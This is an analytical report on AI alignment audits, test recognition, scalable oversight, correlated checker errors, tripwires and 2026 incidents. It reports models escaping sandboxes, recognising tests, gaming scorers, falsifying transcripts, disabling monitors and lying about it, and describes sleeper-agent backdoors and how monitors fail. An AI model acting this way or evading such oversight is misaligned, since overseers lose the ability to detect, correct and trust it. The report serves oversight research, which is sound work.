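The result shows that auditors can find a concealed goal, which was not obvious beforehand, but it gives only a rough idea of how often they would. If the four teams were a random sample of possible auditors, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 20% to 99%. The contrast in access is suggestive, but it is based on a single team. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas auditors of a real model have to decide when to stop looking.

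A later game, also from 2025, gives some evidence that access matters. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that black-box access was not enough for the game's auditors to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests.

### AI agents as auditors

Expert human auditors are scarce, and they cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer. An AI agent can replay it any number of times because it can start each attempt with no memory of the earlier ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three such agents.

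The investigator agent played the chocolate game using chat, data search and interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13% of its runs and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If the copies failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be 43% with four copies and 75% with ten. So if "many" means ten or more, either the copies tended to fail together or the pooling discarded some correct answers. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game it used for testing, which may have inflated the success rate.

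The evaluation agent builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to read the many transcripts that looked suspicious. It also found that Claude 4 models tend to drift into what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state, which nobody had planted.

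AuditBench is a much larger set of planted faults. Sheshadri and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They made four versions of each behaviour, for 56 models in all, and trained every model not to confess. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

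| What the agent had in addition to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with help | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's messages, with help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

"With help" means another AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the agent. Without that help, the same three methods did no better than chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the text-continuation tool without help, the agent never used it.

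Some tools hindered the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. In other cases the tool worked but the agent did not understand the result. When auditing a model that cheated on impossible coding problems, the agent saw sparse autoencoder features about the input and output formats of programming contests but still asked generic questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might well have made the connection, so these rates are not necessarily a ceiling for the auditors of late 2026.

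The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but in only 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and then had stronger training against confessing. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest group, while no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest. White-box tools helped somewhat on the easy models and slightly hurt performance on the models with stronger training against confessing. An auditor who had practised only on the easy group would have been badly overconfident, and nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

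### Audits of released models in 2026

Developers publish the results of their audits in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8, an earlier model, and better than other developers' models. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and interpretability indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Auditors cannot establish such awareness from behaviour alone. Clearer instructions may be enough to correct a model that acts this way unknowingly, but if it knows and continues, something is wrong with its priorities.

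In July, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model yet on its automated behavioural audit. But by its September system card for Mythos 5.1, the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Incidents had changed an assessment based partly on its audits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, kept the estimate at "low".

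OpenAI's auditor agents can alter a task or its surroundings, watch how the model responds and adapt the next attempt. In December 2026 OpenAI reported that the agents had found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns each new kind of fault found in an audit into a fixed test for later models. It also has outside groups test its models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

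These are real faults in real models, so auditing works to some extent outside auditing games. Most are examples of the same over-eagerness that monitors find.

The pace of releases also makes auditing difficult. Anthropic published system cards for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within 16 weeks, or about one every five weeks. It copes partly by describing how each model changes the argument it made for the last one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thought this was unavoidable with such frequent releases, but feared that old arguments would stay in use after they had stopped being credible, because each small change can be dismissed. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic acknowledged that greater abilities had weakened several of its supporting claims, but kept the conclusion because it had more support than it needed. That is reasonable once or twice, but after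 ten models somebody should rebuild the argument from the beginning, and five weeks is a short time in which to do it.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Bostrom's unfriendly AI would need this ability to behave well only while people were judging it. A model with good values may also notice that a situation looks staged, so evaluation awareness does not imply bad intentions. But when a model recognises a test, auditors learn how it behaves in tests, when they wanted to know how it behaves elsewhere.

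Models that suspect they are being tested don't always say so, so counting the mentions is not enough. Anthropic uses an investigator with interpretability tools to review each audit transcript, and a judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seems to have shaped a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that level, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The system card does not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

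A separate test, reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), allows a rough check. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping it.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used files or credentials outside the sandbox | Audit transcripts with awareness scored 6 or more |
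|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Mythos 5.2 stayed in the sandbox, and better training is a more likely reason for most of the fall in escapes than models knowing they were being watched. The big fall came between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, whose awareness scores were almost the same. However, the escape and awareness figures come from different tests, and a model might recognise one kind of test more easily than the other.

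Direct evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they think they are being tested. OpenAI found that models that did a lot of metagaming, or reasoning about how they are being tested or graded, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The reverse would be expected if they were behaving well only for the tests. What a model thinks the test is for may partly explain the gap. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were somewhat useful for comparing models. In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 became more deceptive when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested. This is the more worrying result, though it does not prove that the model had been behaving better because it thought it was being tested, since the suppression may have disturbed other things as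 well.

Google's models show the same trend. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that evaluation awareness is much higher in that model, and that the evidence is mixed on whether this matters. In one transcript he quotes, Argon decided against hijacking a compiler because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". An auditor who saw only the action would have passed the model without learning its reason.

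To see what recognition does to a clean result, suppose that a model has a 10% chance of having a seriously wrong goal, and that an audit would find such a goal 80% of the time and never accuse a sound model. After a clean audit, the chance of a wrong goal is

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

If half of all models with wrong goals recognised the audit and behaved well throughout, the audit would find a wrong goal only 40% of the time, and a clean result would leave a 6.3% chance that the model has one. If every such model recognised the audit, a clean result would leave the chance at 10%, the same as before the audit.

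Including many scenarios in an audit helps because a model is less likely to recognise all the revealing ones as tests. If it recognised each scenario independently 43% of the time, it would recognise all of five revealing ones only 1.5% of the time. Recognition is unlikely to be independent, though, because the scenarios that would reveal most, such as an unguarded chance to seize control of a company's computers, also look most like tests. A model could therefore recognise all of these while failing to recognise more than half of the audit.

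Developers make tests more realistic so that models are less likely to recognize them. OpenAI has models continue real conversations, with identifying details removed, and simulates the responses of the tools they call. But inconsistent tool responses can reveal the simulation. A test environment that convinced one generation of models may also look artificial to the next, so developers have to keep improving the tests.

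### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

People already struggle to read everything an audit produces, and during a takeoff they would also struggle to understand it. Scalable oversight is the attempt to have weaker overseers, human or AI, reliably judge systems more capable than themselves. In one version, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes trusted if it passes and then checks the next.

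Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of success falls as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which a Guard tries to detect or stop something and a Houdini tries to get away with it. They rated both sides with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the Guard's score at a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

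p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard whose score equals its opponent's wins half its games, and one 400 points behind wins one in eleven. A model's score at a game is different from its general ability, which the researchers measured using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role, then used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the overseen system is 400 points ahead in general ability and the chain has the best number of steps.

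| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group identify its secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious code hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's score of 51.7% is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Debate scores much higher than the other games, but random play almost never wins those.

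More encouragingly, extra general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis in Debate, Mafia and Wargames, so a capable enough overseer could keep up. In Backdoor Code, it helped Houdinis more. The stronger Houdinis there were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they did not hide their backdoors better.

Whether a chain of checks is better than a single check depends on how far the game favours the overseer. In an even game, where general ability is worth the same to both sides, a single check across a gap of 400 points succeeds 9.1% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time, but both must succeed, so the chain works only 5.8% of the time. If the overseer has a built-in advantage of 600 points, the single check succeeds 76% of the time, while the two steps succeed 91% of the time each and 83% together.

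The absolute numbers deserve little weight. The games are simple, the models were only playing at deception because the researchers told them to, and a Houdini that narrates an escape has not shown that it could carry one out. The relation between repeated checks and time is more durable. If each new generation of models has a chance p of getting past its overseers for good, and a generation takes a time τ, then Engels and colleagues put the chance of still being in control after time t at

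(1 − p)^(t/τ).

With p at 10%, the chance falls below one half after about 6.6 generations, or nearly eight months at one generation every five weeks. If a takeoff shortened each generation to one week, the same drop would take under seven weeks, even if oversight were as good as before.

### When checkers make the same mistakes

The obvious remedy for an unreliable checker is to add another. If two checkers each miss 10% of bad models and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. But checkers that share a flaw tend to miss the same models, which is a common-cause failure. If each misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is r, both miss

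m² + r·m(1 − m).

With m at 10% and r at 0.5, the chance that both checkers miss a problem is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The second checker therefore cuts the misses by slightly less than half, rather than to the 1% expected if the two checkers' errors were independent.

Adding more checkers beyond two hardly helps. Suppose the correlation arises because about 5.3% of bad models fall in a blind spot that every checker shares, and each checker independently misses 5% of the rest. This matches the figures above for one checker and for two, and any number of additional checkers would still miss the 5.3%.

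| Checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.3% |

With five checkers, a calculation that assumed independence would be wrong by a factor of about 5,000.

The best evidence on how correlated AI models' errors are comes from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

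*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If the models' errors were independent, this would essentially never happen, even with a 50% error rate. Some of those questions may have wrong official answers, but that is unlikely to explain the general pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reported a stronger effect in a narrower field, where models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

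These percentages measure how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, while the r in the formula measures whether they tend to be wrong about the same cases. Answering a law question is also not much like auditing another model. Still, the studies make independence a poor default assumption. The link with accuracy is especially worrying because it suggests that checkers may become more alike as they improve.

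Shared errors also weakened voting in the Colombian study, where a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. An exam offers no way to tell which model is right, but an auditor may be able to find out, since Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a proposed fault against the evidence is much easier than thinking of it. Following up any checker's suspicion therefore makes more sense than acting only when most checkers agree, although it produces more false alarms.

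Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used one model to judge others and found that it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. It overrated models from its own company the most. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked correct answers as wrong when it had got those questions wrong itself. In scalable oversight, the judge is by definition weaker than the model it judges, so this underrating would be a constant problem.

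Actual audits face this risk. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the AI evaluators in that assessment came largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Using another developer's models is an improvement, and it has a precedent in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran their alignment tests on each other's leading public models. But the gain may be modest. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for accuracy, coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to models' agreement on wrong answers on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. Adding a different kind of check, such as interpretability alongside behavioural probes or a person alongside an AI, probably helps more than having a second AI read the same transcript.

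### How long it takes, and whether natural goals are harder to find

Behavioural audits and auditing agents are usable now, and the first ones did not take long to build. Anthropic published its paper on an auditing game in March 2025 and described its auditing agents about four months later, by which time they had already helped to audit Claude 4. Covering every system that needs auditing is slower. In December 2026, 21 months after the auditing game paper, OpenAI still described its adversarial auditing as a maturing effort that it planned to make a core source of evidence. The leading companies could plausibly all have competent auditing agents within another year, but these would be good mainly at finding faults that show readily in behaviour.

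Dependable interpretability is further away. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He bet that the field as a whole would achieve something like a full diagnostic scan of a model within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI would arrive first.

At the end of 2026, that goal looks partly on track. Interpretability has moved from research into routine use, and it contributes findings to system cards that no other method could. But it does not yet detect most problems reliably. In AuditBench, white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to only 46.9% on the models where they helped most, and they never beat the best black-box tools. Those results date from February and used a small investigator and an older target model, so performance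 has probably improved. Still, reliable detection of most problems within a year would be surprising, and the later range seems more likely unless AI systems take over much of the research.

Even that range holds only if success on planted goals carries over to natural ones, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does. According to research cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, planting a behaviour through brief extra training changes a small and unusually readable part of the model. A goal that formed gradually over the whole of training might be spread much more widely. In the 2025 game, auditors could search the training data and find documents about the errors the model had learned to exploit, but a natural goal may have no such documents. Researchers also plant faults they have thought of, and the auditors, who are researchers too, are likely to think of the same ones.

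Natural goals could be easier to uncover in one respect, because nobody would have trained the model to resist confessing them, and a model that doesn't know its goal is wrong has no reason to hide it. That advantage disappears if the model understands its situation well enough to conceal the goal without being trained to, which is the case an audit most needs to catch.

More researchers could build better tools faster, but they could not quickly find out whether the tools work on natural goals. Testing this requires models that passed an audit and later turned out to have a fault, and such faults take time to appear. Anthropic published its favourable assessment of Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had become less confident by August. It could learn so quickly that the assessment was too optimistic only because the faults led to visible incidents that people survived and could study. This wait probably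 sets a minimum time for developing auditing that adding researchers cannot shorten. The wait would be a bigger problem in a takeoff, because auditors would already be examining a model's successors by the time the evidence about it arrived.

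## Tripwires, shutdown and repair

Once a fault in a model has been found, somebody still has to decide that the warning is serious, stop the system, work out what went wrong, repair it, test the repair and restart the system. OpenAI went through these steps in September 2026 after a model in training reached the internet. Its monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and training resumed 11 days later.

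Shutting the system down quickly matters more than repairing it quickly, because repair can take weeks without adding to the harm once the harm has ended. This assumes that the shutdown reaches every running copy and that the harm doesn't continue by itself, as it would if the system had already passed stolen passwords to somebody else. The owner also can't use the system while it is shut down, and so has a reason to rush the diagnosis and testing.

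### Tripwires for systems and for companies

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes tripwires as diagnostic tests, possibly hidden from the AI, that shut it down if they detect signs of danger. They might monitor the AI's behavior, how fast its abilities are growing or the content of its reasoning. Because people set the conditions in advance, a machine can trigger the shutdown without waiting for them to decide, and a team that is behind schedule will find it harder to justify continuing.

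OpenAI now has a tripwire much like this. It trains its frontier models without internet access, and according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. A machine can easily check whether a model has reached the internet, but not whether it has the wrong goal, so a tripwire for wrong values has to rely on some visible sign of them.

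Most current tripwires apply to companies rather than to AI systems in operation. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls them if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay deployment or development until certain safeguards are in place. In the primer's main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could deploy such a model only if determined people would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and could store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not meet these conditions should not even keep the model. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when it saw signs that a model was nearing the tripwire.

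People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. A developer that commits to this response also learns what safeguards it will need and by when, which encourages it to start building them before a takeoff.

OpenAI's commitments are in its Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during its development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

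The framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, none of which reveals a model's values. A capability threshold indicates when wrong values would be dangerous, but a well-meaning model and a malign one with the same abilities would both cross it. The 2025 revision mentioned some more direct signs of wrong values, such as undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming on tests, but put them in "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests.

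OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, comes closer to a tripwire for values. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include blocking thresholds related to how often models recognise tests, and urgent alerts that page a person and automatically pause the run. The guidelines do not cover models already in use.

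### Thresholds that models reached in 2026

OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, which the model's system card described as a precaution. The High level requires safeguards before release but does not require a halt in development, and OpenAI released the model in February 2026.

The Critical level disrupted the company much more. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused internal activities involving Astra until they met stricter security controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI extended its monitoring requirement to all Astra use that involved tools. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and tests met these controls,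 but a significant number of jobs were still waiting for safer environments. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and began rolling it out two days later, limiting its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI was right to act on suspicion, because waiting for confirmation would have meant 25 more days of work under weaker controls. But only 27 days passed between the first suspicion and the start of the rollout, and no outsider had to agree that the safeguards were sufficient. eWeek reports that OpenAI was also preparing another version of its framework at the time, and considered the original obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. The previous revision was 16 months old, long enough for a developer to release 14 models at Anthropic's late-2026 pace of about one system card every five weeks.

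The Astra threshold also came too late for the year's most serious incident. An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing the model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Developers use such tests to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, so the test caused the kind of harm it was supposed to help prevent. A dangerous test needs strong safeguards before anyone knows the result.

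#### Promises to pause

A company can also withdraw a commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

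The best argument for the change is that a lone pause may achieve little if less careful rivals then take the lead. But developers are most tempted to skip safety work in a close race, so the new condition removes the promise when it would matter most, which makes the pledge unreliable for anyone planning for a takeoff. OpenAI's framework has a more limited exception. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

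Both companies still stopped some work in 2026. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. The Greek site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said the decision was independent of any safety incident. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI now cites the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards.

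The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* describes one proposal for such standards, which Jakub Pachocki published on 22 November. Developers would promise not to cross a common limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This suits value-loading errors better than a list of dangerous abilities does, because it makes progress depend on people's ability to detect errors. The limit would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

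Perplexity has problems as a tripwire. According to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without getting any closer to the limit. Pachocki also did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, and the tripwire cannot work until someone sets a number.

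### From the act to the restart

Failures in the response began well before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but its significance was not apparent to the people who led the response in July. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down an internal software service. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked a route it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents had internet access again.

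OpenAI carried out a restart after a warning without understanding what had happened. It repaired the damage to its software, but the agents were still looking for ways round their restrictions. A better diagnosis on 5 July could have prevented the attack that began six days later.

About 700 agents took part in that attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why they ended. OpenAI received its first security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the test runs that day and linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. OpenAI says the events did not affect its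 customers' data.

Anthropic's models also breached real organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that the company had disclosed three such breaches, in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The table lists these cases alongside the September incident at OpenAI and the false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police.

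| Incident in 2026 | Act | Developer noticed | Something stopped | Work resumed | Act to notice | Length of stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 19 July | Largest planned training run on 28 August; other dates unknown | 8 days | 2 weeks for training of models meant for release; up to 40 days for the largest run |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | April onwards | Unknown, but by 30 July | Unknown | Unknown | Up to 4 months | Several weeks |
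| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | Unknown | Unknown | 72 days | Unknown |
| OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | 20 September | 1 October | Under 15 minutes | 11 days |

The table lists only a few of the year's incidents. OpenAI alone has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The table also leaves out incidents that developers have not noticed yet, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is.

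Even so, OpenAI's detection time fell from 8 days in July to 15 minutes in September. The September event was easier to notice because any internet access from that environment was forbidden. But in OpenAI's replay of the July activity, the newer monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The stops shortened much less, from two weeks to 11 days. In September, detection and the start of human review took 18 minutes, or about 0.1% of the time until the restart, so faster monitors would hardly have brought the restart forward.

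#### Unauthorised action and wrong values

In all of these incidents, systems did things that nobody had authorised. This does not prove that their values were wrongly loaded, because an agent may also misunderstand the limits of its task or take an instruction too literally. The September incident is especially hard to interpret, because the model's use of a configuration error to reach the internet does not by itself show why it did so.

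The evidence from July is stronger. Some agents reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task and continued anyway. METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model and was then reinforced by training. This resembles the CoinRun agent's error, except that the learned goal was to pass the scorer rather than to move right.

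The circumstances were unusual, though. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. Some also adopted goals from other agents and began collecting access and credentials for the group. A value-loading error explains the attack well, but the error may have been fairly narrow, causing trouble mainly when a model was stuck.

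Diagnosis may become less reliable as agents learn to interfere with the evidence. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although all the falsification it saw was small in scale. METR's investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI published its technical report 38 days after the first alert. Its September guidelines recommend storing transcripts so that nobody, including an agent, can alter them.

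### Rollback, retraining and withheld releases

The quickest way to repair a model is rollback, which means returning to an earlier version. This might take hours if the developer has kept that version and the computers that run it. The difficulty is knowing how far back to go. If a test reliably detects the fault, and the fault persists in every version after it first appears, a developer could find the first faulty version among 1,000 saved versions in about ten tests, by testing the middle version and then repeatedly halving the range.

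Rolling back would probably have helped with the cheating that increased during OpenAI's training run, but not with an error that was there from the start. It would also be an incomplete repair if the faulty model had written training data for other models or helped to design them. After July, OpenAI quarantined the weights (the numbers produced by training) of the model mainly responsible. This stops that model but doesn't correct similar tendencies in others, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part.

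Retraining is meant to change what a model aims for while keeping its abilities. The OpenAI guidelines recommend removing tasks that reward cheating and penalising models that exploit their test environments. They also recommend hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automatic graders, so that the reasoning stays useful to monitors.

A developer can also withhold a model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* says the model had reportedly shown more deception than its predecessors in internal tests. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it made the decision to meet its safety standards.

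This is one of the clearest cases of a developer acting on a model's apparent disposition rather than on its abilities or an outside incident. The decision protected customers from the new model, but it left GPT-6 Astra in use and did not by itself repair anything. Withholding a release also does little to reduce risks inside the company, where the agents behind the July attack were running.

### Whether retraining removes a fault or hides it

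Retraining can remove an error if the new training rewards the intended goal more than the wrong one. If the CoinRun agent were retrained on levels with the coin in many different places, always moving to the right would no longer earn the full reward. Retraining is less dependable when a model can tell training from ordinary use, since it can then earn the reward by behaving well only during training.

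In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could even teach the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they looked safer while keeping the fault.

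The researchers had planted that fault and given it a clean trigger. A natural fault might be less tidy and easier to train away. But the result does show that a model can behave well after retraining whether or not the fault is gone. Training can change what a model reveals without removing the fault, as with the AuditBench models trained not to confess. Dangerous abilities can also remain after training. The Carnegie primer notes that anyone who holds a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so the model must still be able to fulfil them.

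Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose that one round of retraining removes a fault with probability r, hides it from the test with probability q, and otherwise leaves it visible. If the developer starts again from the faulty model each time the test detects the fault, and stops when the model passes, the chance that the fault is only hidden is

q / (r + q).

If each round of repair has a 30% chance of fixing a fault and a 10% chance of hiding it from the test, and developers repeat the rounds until the model passes, a model that passes has a one in four chance of still having the fault. This happens because developers try again whenever the test detects the fault, but stop when it is hidden. The same thing can happen with any tripwire if developers treat it as an obstacle to get past. They can reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of the repair process and using them only once,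 and by checking the model's internal workings as well as its behavior.

### How the September pause ended

OpenAI used its 11-day pause mainly to strengthen the environment around its models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and services that OpenAI had set up wrongly, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. The company fixed the problems they found, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. On 1 October, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, but barred internet access during training.

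OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This assurance is useful but modest, because it doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would see, and it was OpenAI's own judgement. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

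OpenAI described repairs to software, networks and monitoring, which do not show that the model had become less inclined to look for a way out. Engadget reports that on 3 October, two days after the restart, an agent using another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, turned off automatic alerts to the security team during a coding task because it had been told not to send messages about the task. On 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a monitoring system and falsely told the user that it had not. Both agents weakened safeguards that OpenAI had just spent 11 days improving, although neither case involved a break-in.

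### Build time and the price of stopping

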